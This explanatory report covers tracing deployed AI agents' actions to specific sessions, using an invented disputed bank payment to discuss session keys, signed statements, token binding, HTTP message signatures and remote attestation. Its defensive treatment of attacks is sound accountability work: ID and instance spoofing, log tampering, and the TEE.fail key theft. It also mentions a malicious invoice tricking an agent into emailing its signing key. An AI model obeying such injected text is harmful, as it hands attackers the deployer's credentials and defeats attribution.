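# Tracing the outputs and tool actions of deployed AI systems to specific instances

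## What does it mean to trace an action to one AI instance?

Attribution of AI actions means establishing, after the event, which running AI system sent a message, made a payment or changed a file, and on whose behalf. The practice grew out of computer security, where administrators have long logged which user or program did what. It also uses marks from cryptography that let an outsider check a record without simply trusting the party that kept it. Attribution is harder for AI systems than for ordinary software because one model can serve thousands of conversations at once from identical weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output), often through a single shared account. An auditor may therefore know that "the AI" made a payment but not which conversation led to it.

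The question became practical once companies connected language models to tools. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observed that AI systems can now buy things, send emails and run code, and that after a harmful act investigators have to find out which system did it and who authorised it.

"The AI" can mean several things. A model is a set of trained parameters, stored as a very large file of numbers. A system is a model together with the software that runs it and offers it to users. This distinction comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving individual AI systems in use something like a serial number. Its example is ChatGPT with GPT-4, which comprises the parameters of a particular version of GPT-4 and the chat software around them. A deployer is an organisation that runs a system for users,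 whether or not it trained the model. Deployers can form a chain if one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third.

The runtime is the ordinary software that passes inputs to the model and carries out the tool calls it requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls this layer the harness. A language model produces text. When that text contains a request to pay a supplier, the runtime reads the request, attaches a password or key that it normally holds, and contacts the bank. This matters for evidence because the bank deals only with the runtime, never with the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that the deployer generally has access to everything a system outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what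 reaches its own service.

### A disputed payment

In this invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent for its own staff, which makes the company the deployer. The agent is a language model with tools for reading invoices, looking up suppliers and instructing payments through the bank's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). One service, meaning one running program, hosts 64 sessions of the agent at the same time. At 14:03:07 UTC on 3 March, one of those sessions pays £18,400 to the wrong supplier.

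The bank's API log records the event in a single line, which gives the time, the service account used for the request, the operation, the amount, the payee and a success code. A service account is a login for a program rather than a person, and all 64 sessions use the same one. Identifying one session among 64 takes six bits of information (log₂ 64 = 6), and the account name provides none. The timestamp may rule out some sessions if the company's own logs show which were active, but on a busy afternoon several tool calls can fall within one second.

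The line could also appear if no session had requested the payment, since an engineer or intruder with the account's access token could have sent the same request without using a model. Nor does the line show which version of the model was running, who had opened the session, what the session had read beforehand, or whether the payee sent to the bank was the one the model had named.

Other common identifiers are little better at singling out an instance. Chan and colleagues noted that API tokens usually belong to a user or a device and do not identify the same entity across services. A request can include an AI system's name as text, but any attacker can copy it. User accounts only separate one user's AI activity from another's. Reid and colleagues list shared service accounts among the ordinary ways an organisation loses the link between an agent's action and an accountable person. Another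 is having an agent serve several people without logging whom each task was for.

### Where one instance ends and another begins

Chan and colleagues define an instance as an abstraction that corresponds to "a context window and an (initial) user". The context window is the text a model processes to produce its next output, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. For most purposes, an instance is a chat session or one run of an agent.

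Chan and colleagues chose the instance as their unit because separate instances of one system can behave quite differently, through the user's instructions, an attacker's interference or a malfunction. Instances are also causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share. Attribution to an instance is useful because, if one session misread an invoice, the contents of the other 63 are irrelevant by default. That default may not hold here, because the 64 purchasing sessions all draw on one bank account, and a shared bank account is Chan and colleagues' example of something through which instances can affect each other.

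Regenerating a response creates a new instance. Suppose a conversation produces output *a* at time *t*, and the user regenerates the response and receives *b* instead. The conversation can now continue from either output. The two branches share everything before *t* but need not influence each other afterwards, so Chan and colleagues would give them separate IDs, each linked to the common ancestor. In the purchasing case, an employee might ask the agent to settle an invoice, receive a request for clarification, regenerate, and get a response that includes the payment. This looks like one conversation on screen, but an auditor who retrieved only the abandoned branch would find the request for clarification and no payment. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the original ID when a saved session is reopened, because the earlier history still helps to explain what the session does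 next.

Persistent memory complicates the definition of an instance, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that its working version leaves memory out. A fuller version in the appendix describes an instance by its initial user and its history of interaction, starting when the system loads for that user. Suppose a session on 1 March stored a note wrongly saying that a supplier had changed its bank details, and a session on 3 March read the note and paid accordingly. These are two instances, and the later one made the payment, but the error entered through the earlier one. Treating all sessions that share a memory as one instance would avoid this split, but it would also merge the company's 64 sessions, so identifying the instance would no longer show which session acted. It seems better to keep the narrow unit and record which session wrote each stored note and which session read it. Agents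 without memory pose a different problem. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, observes that they have no stable basis for a continuous identity across sessions.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, fit the definition more easily. Each has its own context window, and the appendix allows the initial user to be a software system, so a sub-agent is an instance whose user is the agent that started it. Chan and colleagues illustrate the value of linking the two with a scam operation in which a user launches an agent to make fraudulent phone calls and the agent creates sub-agents through several deployers. The police follow the linked IDs from a call record back to the original agent and its user. However, the links exist only if somebody notices the sub-agent's creation, and *Visibility into AI Agents* warned that methods for detecting it were lacking.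 A user can also paste the text of one session into another, which leaves no link.

A deployed system's underlying model can change in the middle of a session. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance, and they hold that the system part should change whenever the underlying model does. A mid-session swap therefore changes the full identifier, even though the context window and the user stay the same. A log should record the model version at every action, because a version recorded only at the start of the session could be wrong by the time of a later action. The swap may be a routine update or an attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes among its threats an agent that keeps a validly registered identity while an altered model runs behind it.

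The definition doesn't mention processes or machines, so 64 sessions inside one program are 64 instances. The operating system treats them as one program, and a credential that the program holds covers them all. Their computations are not perfectly separate either. Chan and colleagues note that if one graphics processor handles two instances, implementation errors or shortcuts in the arithmetic could let one interfere with the other. A more likely problem for the purchasing company is a bug in the runtime that records one session's tool call under another's identifier.

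### Hashes, signatures, certificates and MACs

An identifier by itself doesn't prove who is presenting it. A session number in a log is only a claim about which session acted, because anyone who can write to the log can enter a different number. Several cryptographic methods can make such claims verifiable.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If someone changes £18,400 to £18,401 in a payment record, about half the bits of its hash change. Someone who keeps only the short hash of a long record can therefore check later whether the record has been altered. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who controls both the record and the stored hash can edit the record and replace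 the hash with one that matches.

Digital signatures add a secret, the private signing key *sk*. The signer generates it as a pair with a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. Deriving *sk* from *pk* is infeasible in practice. To sign a record *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), usually from a hash of *m*. A checker runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* has not changed since. A valid signature shows that something with access to *sk* signed those exact bytes, but not that the record is true. Reid and colleagues write that when an organisation signs records of its own agents' actions, the signature does not prove that an action happened, but it commits the organisation to the record's accuracy.

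A public key is only a number, and the checker still has to learn whose it is. The checker can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name. Web browsers depend on certificates whenever they open a secure page. The authority has checked who controls the site, and the browser checks the authority's signature. The name in the certificate determines how precisely an action can be traced. A certificate that names the purchasing service, for example, would not help the checker tell its 64 sessions apart.

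A message authentication code (MAC) looks similar, but both parties hold the same secret *k*. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. MACs are fast, and many APIs use them to authenticate requests. They work well between the two parties. The bank knows that it did not compose the payment request itself, so it can conclude from a correct tag that the request came from the company or from someone who had obtained the company's copy of the secret.

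If the dispute reaches a judge, the bank produces the request and its tag. The company answers that the bank also holds *k* and could have computed a correct tag for any request it liked. The judge can recompute the tag, but a match shows only that one of the two holders of *k* made it. With a signature, the bank holds only *pk*, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so the bank could not have made the signature. Whether the company could still deny the record depends on who else could use its signing key, the problem known as non-repudiation.

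### The links an auditor must establish

An auditor who wants to trace the £18,400 to one session and the people behind it has to establish a series of connections, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What the auditor must show in the purchasing case | What the bank's API log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Action to record | That the money moved as the record describes | Time, amount, payee and result |
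| Record to key | Which key signed or authenticated the record | The service account's token, with no signature |
| Key to instance | Which session caused the key to act | Nothing, since all 64 sessions share the account |
| Instance to model version | Which weights were producing the session's output at 14:03:07 | Nothing |
| Instance to instruction and responsible party | What text led to the payment request, who opened the session and who answers for it | The name of the company that holds the account |

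Strength in one link does not make up for weakness in another. If the runtime signed every payment with an excellent key but used the same key for all sessions, a payment record could be traced to the key beyond reasonable doubt, but not to a particular instance. Giving the running program its own credential (a workload identity) is not enough either, because that commonly identifies the machine or container and not the weights inside, as Ramil and colleagues remark of one industry standard.

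Reid and colleagues separate two questions that recur in the table: which agent brought about an outcome (causal attribution) and who authorised it (principal attribution). Either can be answered without the other. The company may learn which session made the payment but have no record of the employee it was working for, or it may know that only the accounts department uses the agent but be unable to identify the session. Causal attribution can also fail when records are complete, because some harms come from many individually reasonable steps, none of them decisive.

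How far the last link should reach depends on the legal purpose. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, distinguishes a "thin" identity, which serves to hold humans accountable for what their agents do, from a "thick" one, which would allow the law to hold an AI agent itself liable. A thick identity therefore requires an identifier that follows a coherent set of goals over time. The paper treats thick identity as the more urgent problem, but a thin identity is enough for an £18,400 payment with a company, a bank and an employee behind it.

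### Tampering and spoofing

These links can be wrong because of an honest mistake or an attack. Chan and colleagues derive the main attacks from the assumptions that an ID's recipient must make. Suppose the company issues an ID for each session and the runtime sends it to the bank with every payment. The bank can rely on the ID only if the company really issued it, nobody has altered it since, and it belongs to the session that made the request. The bank must also trust the company, a question the paper leaves aside.

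Tampering means changing the ID on its way to the recipient, for instance by replacing one session number with another so that suspicion falls on the wrong session. Chan and colleagues point to TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, as the existing defence. TLS protects data in transit well, but it does not protect a log that someone edits later. It also protects the traffic with secrets that both ends share, so, as with MACs, the bank cannot use that traffic to prove to a judge what the company sent.

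ID spoofing means inventing an ID and passing it off as the company's. A digital signature deals with this, provided a trusted third party vouches for the company's public key.

In instance spoofing, the attacker takes a genuine ID and uses it for a different instance. This is the hardest of the attacks to exclude, because the company did sign the ID and every check on that signature succeeds. The defence is to bind the ID to a particular output. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA, a standard that ties signed claims about origin to a piece of content. For a payment, the equivalent would be one signature over the session ID and the payment details together, so that an ID copied from one request would fail on the next. In the purchasing case, however, if a single key inside the service signs for all 64 sessions, a bug in the runtime, or an intruder who controls it, can still pair any session's ID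 with any payment and obtain a valid signature. *AI Identity* argues that because weights can run in many places at once, nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware.

Verification also doesn't show that the information in an ID is correct. Chan and colleagues warn that a deployer may link an ID to the wrong documentation or fail to update it, and that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations against users who lack the means to contest them. They say an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

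### How mature instance identity is

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues described several early-stage proposals, including identifiers for specific instances that could, for example, distinguish two conversations with the same model. They judged it too soon to say whether any of the proposals would work at scale, and named cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as the open problems.

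Nine months later Reid and colleagues gave an answer that depends on the setting. They recommend persistent IDs that distinguish individual instances, and they say mature standards already exist for linking agents to accountable people within a single organisation. On that view, the purchasing company's shared account was poor practice that the company could have fixed before March. Between organisations, the two sides' records cannot be linked unless the parties build a shared identity layer and a log they both trust. On the open internet, the technical standards for agent credentials are also mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, the free automated service that made website certificates nearly universal.

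In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten design tenets for agent identity. They include giving each agent its own identity and recording its actions in a tamper-evident trail it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In an earlier draft, NIST asked industry whether an agent's identity should persist or attach to a specific task, which bears on what counts as an instance (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes agent identification as a recurring theme at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),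 which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One session was devoted to delegation and the traceability of agents' interactions. Much of the discussion, she adds, concerned problems that the standards community had been working on for decades.

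## How is a signing key tied to one running instance?

A signature can single out an instance only if somebody checked beforehand which instance would hold the key. Companies already make a similar check on ordinary programs, often with the open standard SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and SPIRE, the software that implements it. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

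### Checking the machine, then the process

A SPIFFE name resembles a web address. It has a domain that the company chooses and a path such as "payments/purchasing-agent". An administrator registers the name with a central SPIRE server, along with the properties a program must have to receive it, such as running under a certain user account. A helper program on each machine does the local work. (SPIRE's documentation calls this helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a machine rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS:

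1. The helper obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine and sends it to the server. The server confirms with AWS that the document is valid, looks up further properties of the machine, and issues the helper a certificate of its own.
2. The server sends the helper the registered names that apply to this machine. The helper generates a key pair for each name, the server signs a certificate for the public half, and the helper stores the result.
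3. The purchasing service starts up and asks the helper for its certificate over a channel inside the machine. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties, such as its user account or the location of its program file.
4. If the properties match a registered name, the helper hands over the certificate and the private key.

The purchasing service presents no password at any point, so there is no starting secret for an intruder to steal.

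The machine check proves that AWS recognises the machine, but not that the machine is free of intruders. The process check proves only that the operating system reported a process with the registered properties. An intruder with full control of the machine can falsify that report and read the keys in the helper's store. Anyone allowed to edit the registrations can give the purchasing agent's name to a different program, and anyone who holds the server's own signing key can issue a certificate in any name.

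In SPIRE, the helper generates the process's private key, usually before the process requests it, and SPIFFE's delivery format requires the key to be unencrypted. Both the helper and the service have therefore held the key by the time the service first signs with it. The helper also stores one certificate for each registration, so two copies of the purchasing service that run on one machine and match the same registration would receive the same key, and a signature would not show which copy had acted.

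The certificates expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for a simpler kind of signed token. It also lists the server's audit log as off by default, so a company that expects disputes has to turn it on.

### Why the certificate usually stops at the process

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts the project, and its *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes two levels of checking. The first covers the infrastructure a program runs on, and the second covers how the program came to be running there. Neither level includes the context window, so the helper cannot tell the 64 sessions apart.

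SPIFFE lets the administrator decide what the path means and permits a random string, so a name could in principle denote a single session. In practice, names usually denote a service or a service account. *X.509-SVID Customization*, from Defakto, a company that sells identity services for software, gives a typical example in which the name combines a cluster (a group of machines managed together), a subdivision of that cluster and a service account. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and every session running under that account would present the same name throughout that time.

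The company could instead run each session in its own container, an environment that isolates a program from others, and register a name for each session. SPIRE could then distinguish the sessions, and the operating system would keep their keys in separate memory. This adds computing overhead and can delay a new session's certificate, because by default the server refreshes its list of registrations every five seconds. That delay is a drawback for a sub-agent that runs for only a few seconds.

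### A separate key for each session

The purchasing company could use fewer computing resources by keeping all 64 sessions in one process and adding a second layer of keys. When an employee opens a session, the runtime generates a new key pair for it, *sk*₁ and *pk*₁. It then contacts an issuing service, a separate program that holds the company's own signing key, *sk*₀. The runtime identifies itself with its SPIRE certificate and proves that it holds *sk*₁ by signing a random number the service has just sent. Without this proof, the runtime could mistakenly register one session's public key under another session's name.

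The issuing service then signs a short statement, *c*, with these fields:

| Field | Content in the purchasing case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's name and a label for its signing key | Lets the bank look up the right public key |
| Session ID | A random 128-bit number | Separates this session from every other |
| Parent session | Empty, or the ID of the session that this one branched from or that started it | Links regenerated replies and sub-agents to their origin |
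| Session public key | *pk*₁ | Lets the bank check what the session signs |
| Model version | The exact release in use when the company issued the statement | Connects the session to a set of weights |
| User reference | A random string that only the company can match to an employee | Connects the session to a person without naming them to the bank |
| Audience | The bank's payment API | Stops anyone from using the statement elsewhere |
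| Issue and expiry times | 13:58:20 and 14:28:20 UTC on 3 March | Limits the damage if the key leaks |

The user reference should be random. If it were a plain hash of the employee's email address, anyone with a staff list could identify the employee by hashing every address on it and looking for a match.

When the session requests the £18,400 payment, the runtime writes a request record, *r*. This contains the type of operation, the destination, the time, a random number for one-time use, a hash of the payment details and a hash of the statement *c*. The runtime signs *r* with *sk*₁ and sends everything to the bank, which checks it in this order:

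1. Find the company's public key, *pk*₀, in the bank's own records from when the company opened the account. A key that arrives with the request is worthless for this purpose, because an attacker can send one too.
2. Verify the signature on the statement with *pk*₀. Until this succeeds, the fields are only text that anyone could have typed.
3. Check that the statement names the bank as its audience and has not expired.
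4. Take *pk*₁ from the statement and use it to verify the signature on the request record.
5. Recompute the hashes of the payment details and the statement, and compare them, the operation and the destination with the record.
6. Reject the request if the record is more than a minute or so old, or if the one-time number has appeared before. Otherwise someone could send a genuine payment twice.
7. Decide whether this session may make this payment. The earlier steps establish where the request came from, and a correctly signed request can still exceed what the session was allowed to do.

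If the bank keeps the statement, the record and both signatures, an auditor can repeat most of these checks months later. By then the statement will have expired, so the auditor has to compare its expiry with the time of the payment. The auditor therefore needs trustworthy evidence of when the bank received the request, because someone who obtained *sk*₁ in April could sign a new record and date it 3 March.

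The bank's single line for 14:03:07 would now have a session ID attached, which supplies the six bits that the shared account left out. But that ID isn't fully reliable, because all 64 private keys are in one program's memory. A bug or an intruder there could still attach a payment to the wrong session, just as with a single shared key. Separate keys reduce the harm from smaller failures. A leaked key exposes one session for at most half an hour, and an intruder who arrives in April can't steal a key that the runtime erased in March. The intruder could still forge a March session with *sk*₀, so that key should stay out of the runtime, preferably in dedicated hardware.

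The fields are also only the company's claims. SPIFFE likewise treats any information in its certificates beyond the name as an assertion by the authority that signed them. It warns that these assertions are generally true when the authority issues the certificate but may be false by the time someone relies on them, and it advises leaving out anything likely to change. The model version can change in the middle of a session, so the runtime should either obtain a new statement at every model change or put the current version in each signed request. With either method, proving that the named weights were running would still require evidence from the hardware.

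International guidance from mid-2026 makes much the same recommendations for what it calls traceable identity. Each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, and its credentials should be narrow in scope, limited in time and impossible for the agent to transfer. This is meant to let the other party to a transaction check whom it is dealing with, and to let investigators attribute an action afterwards or intervene in a system that is causing harm. In the purchasing case, "impossible to transfer" means that the runtime must keep *sk*₁ out of the model's context window. Otherwise, a malicious invoice could trick the model into emailing the key to someone.

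Under the guidance, model developers should also announce material changes, such as further training, so that deployers know when to recheck an agent and its credentials. Organisations need a rule on whether an agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval if it keeps running after the user session that authorised it ends. The statement's expiry time forces that decision. If the employee logs off while the agent is waiting for a supplier's reply, the runtime has to request a new statement when the old one expires, and the issuing service can refuse.

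### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

In March, the purchasing company's service account used a bearer token, which the bank accepts from anyone who presents it. A copy from a log file works as well as the original, so the bank's record could not rule out that an engineer or an intruder had used one. SPIFFE warns that its own signed tokens have this weakness, since an attacker can capture one in transit and use it to impersonate a program. It recommends certificates wherever possible and reserves tokens for cases such as a proxy standing between the two programs.

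A key-bound token can be used only with the matching private key. The IETF has published two ways to make such tokens in its specifications, called RFCs. Both extend OAuth, the common standard for issuing access tokens.

RFC 8705 relies on mutual TLS. When a browser opens a secure page, normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key. The token contains a hash of the client's certificate, which the server receiving the token compares with the certificate presented on the connection. A thief who has copied only the token fails this comparison.

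RFC 9449, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. The client attaches a signed message containing its public key, the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The token contains a hash of the public key. The bank verifies the signature, confirms that the public key matches the hash in the token and checks that the proof matches the request it came with.

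Either method ties a token to one session if that session has its own key. Mutual TLS also requires a separate connection for each session. Programs often send many requests through one open connection, and if the runtime did this for all 64 sessions, the bank would see the same certificate for all of them.

Neither method gives the bank a signature on the payment itself. In mutual TLS, the client signs only the opening exchange, and the payment details have no more protection than in ordinary TLS. A DPoP proof covers the address and the type of request but not the body, which contains the amount and the payee. The bank could show a judge a genuine proof that the session sent a request to the payments address at 14:03:07, but it could claim that the request was for any amount. Both standards defend well against token theft, but resolving a dispute about who ordered what requires a signature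 over the order.

### Signing the web request itself

RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, defines a standard way to make such a signature. The sender chooses which parts of a web request to cover, such as the destination, the type of request and particular headers (labelled lines of information sent with the request). It writes those parts in a fixed format, together with details such as the time and a label for the key, and signs the resulting text. It then adds one header listing what the signature covers and another containing the signature. The receiver rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. To protect the body, the sender puts a hash of the body in a header and signs that header too. The purchasing company could use this format for its request record and put the session statement in another signed header.

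The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is applying the standard to crawlers and AI agents. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote its draft of 1 September 2026. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) starts from the weaknesses of current methods, including that the names programs use to identify themselves to websites are easy to copy. Network addresses are confusing when an agent's operator rents machines from a cloud company that owns the addresses. Sharing a separate secret with every website is impractical for an agent that may visit any of them.

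Under the draft, each signed request includes a URL where the sender publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys from that URL and verifies the signature. Because the URL is the identifier, the website can still recognise a sender that has replaced its keys. If no URL is available, a website that already has the key can still recognise it, but a replacement key would look like a new sender.

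According to Meunier and Major, successful verification proves that someone holding a key published at that URL signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also doesn't cover authenticating human users or delegating authority.

For a payment, it matters which parts of the request the signature covers. The draft requires it to cover only the destination's host name or full address, and TinyFish, a web-agent company, lists the type of request, the path and the hash of the body as optional. A signature with the minimum coverage would remain valid if someone changed the amount from £18,400 to £184,000. Minimum coverage is acceptable for a website deciding whether to admit a visitor, but a bank should require the signature to cover the hash of the body.

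OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, and Cloudflare checks these signatures for websites that use its network. Under Web Bot Auth, every request should carry a signature made with a private key that belongs to the agent's provider. A shop that receives a signed order can therefore establish that ChatGPT agent sent it, but the shop needs OpenAI's records to identify which of the many conversations running at that moment produced it.

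It seems better to put the session's identity in a statement signed by the provider and sent only to a party that needs it, as in the purchasing case. The provider could instead publish a separate key for each session at its URL, but websites keep copies of published keys to avoid fetching them for every request, and those copies would be far less useful if the list changed with each new conversation. Separate keys would also let a website link all of a user's requests within a session.

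### What current products and drafts identify

Most agent-identity schemes name something larger and longer-lived than a session. Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own identity and binds it to the environment the agent runs in, so a thief can't use the credential elsewhere. *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026), an exploratory draft, describes binding a signing key to each agent's name, which has a local part and a domain, like an email address. An agent on a company's own server can get its name when the company installs it. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion to the Web Bot Auth draft, standardises the information an operator publishes about a signing agent. Its fields are based on those OAuth uses to describe an application.

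Ramil and colleagues propose giving each agent a decentralised identifier, which the agent's side creates from a public key without a registrar, because agents can be copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that have no registrar in common. But they also assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so one person may control thousands of agents. A signature would distinguish those agents from one another without revealing that they have the same owner, so the proposal adds a separate layer to link each agent to a responsible human.

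| Scheme | What the name or key identifies | Can it separate the 64 sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE with SPIRE | Usually a service or service account, after a check on the process | Not while they share a process |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine | One agent in its running environment | Not by the agent's identity alone |
| Web Bot Auth (Meunier and Major) | A URL and a key published there | Only with a key for each session |
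| *AAuth-Bootstrap* | A named agent within a domain | Only with a name for each session |
| Decentralised identifiers (Ramil and colleagues) | One agent | Only if each session counts as an agent |
| Session key with a signed statement | One session | Yes, if the runtime pairs keys and sessions correctly |

China's national technical committee TC28 has begun work on standards that would give an agent's software package and its instances separate identifiers. This is the right distinction for an auditor, but its value will depend on whether "instance" comes to mean an installed copy of the software or a single session.

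SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a reply to NIST from a company that sells identity software, recommends giving an agent a long-lived identity tied to the organisation that owns it, but permissions that last for only one task or session. The long-lived identity would support auditing. It would also let a bank recognise the same customer's agent from one month to the next, and a company would have fewer names to manage.

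For the disputed payment, however, the permanent identity would have the same problem as the shared account, because all 64 sessions would present it. The temporary permission could identify the session if it had its own number, belonged to only one session and stayed on record after it expired. SpruceID recommends logging every action with cryptographic attribution, but whether this identifies the session would depend on the permissions, since all 64 sessions could share one permission to pay invoices.

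NIST's planned work also covers only part of the purchasing company's case. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see both the agents and the systems they use, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The company could follow any guidance from this project when it issues keys to its own sessions. The company and the bank would still have to agree on which public key to trust and what the statement's fields mean before the bank could use those keys.

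## How can an auditor know which model and code stood behind the key?

In the purchasing case, the company's signed statement names a model version for the session, but the company may not know whether that version was running. Many companies rent their models from an inference provider, a business that runs models on its own hardware and sells the output. The provider can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider may also switch models for innocent reasons, such as diverting requests to a less loaded variant when it is busy.

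Such differences can affect tool actions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot AI's tests of vendors serving its Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors' tool-calling behaviour was only 61–72% similar to a reference version's. If a degraded copy chose the wrong payee, an auditor who reran the disputed session on a faithful copy might see a different payee and blame the employee for the error.

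### Signed model files

A large model is a folder of files containing the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units (tokens) the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format, OMS, that covers the whole folder with one signature. The signer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. To check a copy, the recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and verifies the signature.

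The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, an open-source system that ties signatures to a login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool. The tool's verification command takes the location of the model files, the signature, the expected signer's identity and the login provider that confirms that identity. The check needs the expected identity because anyone can validly sign a tampered model under their own name.

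OpenSSF observes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. A signature protects the files during that handover, but it doesn't show which files a server later loads into memory. A provider could verify a 70-billion-parameter model and then serve an 8-billion-parameter one. The purchasing company can't verify the files itself because they are on the provider's disks.

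With signing, the version field can contain the hash of the manifest instead of a product name, so the auditor knows exactly which weights the company claimed to be using. A quantised copy has different files and therefore a different hash, so a provider that openly serves one would need a separate manifest for it.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the evidence about the running code comes from the processor instead of the deployer. It requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the processor isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs there. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine this way. If the purchasing company's runtime ran in one, it could prove its identity to the bank as follows:

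1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it. The result is called the measurement.
2. The runtime generates the session's key pair, *sk*₁ and *pk*₁, inside the protected memory.
3. The runtime requests a quote, a short document that contains the measurement and a field for data of the runtime's choosing. The runtime fills this field with a hash of *pk*₁ and a random number that the bank has just sent. The processor signs the quote with its attestation key.
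4. The bank verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the measurement with that of the software it expects, and checks the random number and the hash of *pk*₁.

The hash of *pk*₁ binds the key to the code. Without it, the company could run approved software on one machine, obtain a genuine quote there, and present it with another program's key. With the hash, the bank knows that software with this measurement requested a quote for this key, but not that the private key stayed inside, since the software could have exported it. To rule that out, somebody has to read the source code, then build the program from that source and confirm that it produces the same measurement.

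Most of a model's computation happens on a GPU, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips can also work as TEEs. The GPU signs a report about its own state, and software in the protected virtual machine checks it. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data they exchange.

A server often loads the weights after the virtual machine has started, so the initial measurement doesn't include them. The measured software has to hash the weights as it loads them. It can then refuse any file that differs from the signed manifest, or add the hash to the information that the quote covers. If the model runs on a provider's server and the runtime on the company's, both machines need quotes, and the runtime has to check the provider's quote before it sends a prompt.

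Cai and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of under 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%, and the wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. They consider TEEs the most robust defence against a dishonest provider and adoption the main obstacle, because the provider has to offer attestation and customers need published measurements to compare it with.

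Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers attesting to a listed release can read it. Because the aim is privacy, Apple also designed the servers to discard a user's data after replying. An auditor could establish which releases were eligible to handle a request, but would find no record on the servers of what the model did with it.

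Attestation depends on the attestation key staying inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered attestation keys from current Intel processors using inexpensive equipment attached to the server's memory. Someone with such a key can sign a quote for any software, even software running with no protection. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access to the hardware, and AMD said it planned no fix.

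How much this attack matters to an auditor depends on who had physical access to the machine. If the company rented its server from a large cloud provider, forging a quote would have required help from someone inside the data centre. If the machine stood in the company's own building, the company had the access the attack needs, and the quote is much weaker evidence because the company could have forged it to hide a mistake.

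### Testing which model an API serves

An auditor without access to the provider's hardware can compare the provider's output with that of a trusted copy of the model, but checking for identical text doesn't work. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers with randomness turned off, no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy of the same model. Asking the model its name doesn't work either, because the answer gives at most a family name and a hidden instruction can change it.

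Statistical tests compare many replies instead. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed, collects replies from the API and from a trusted copy and measures how similar they are. One version counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* is the API, the test computes

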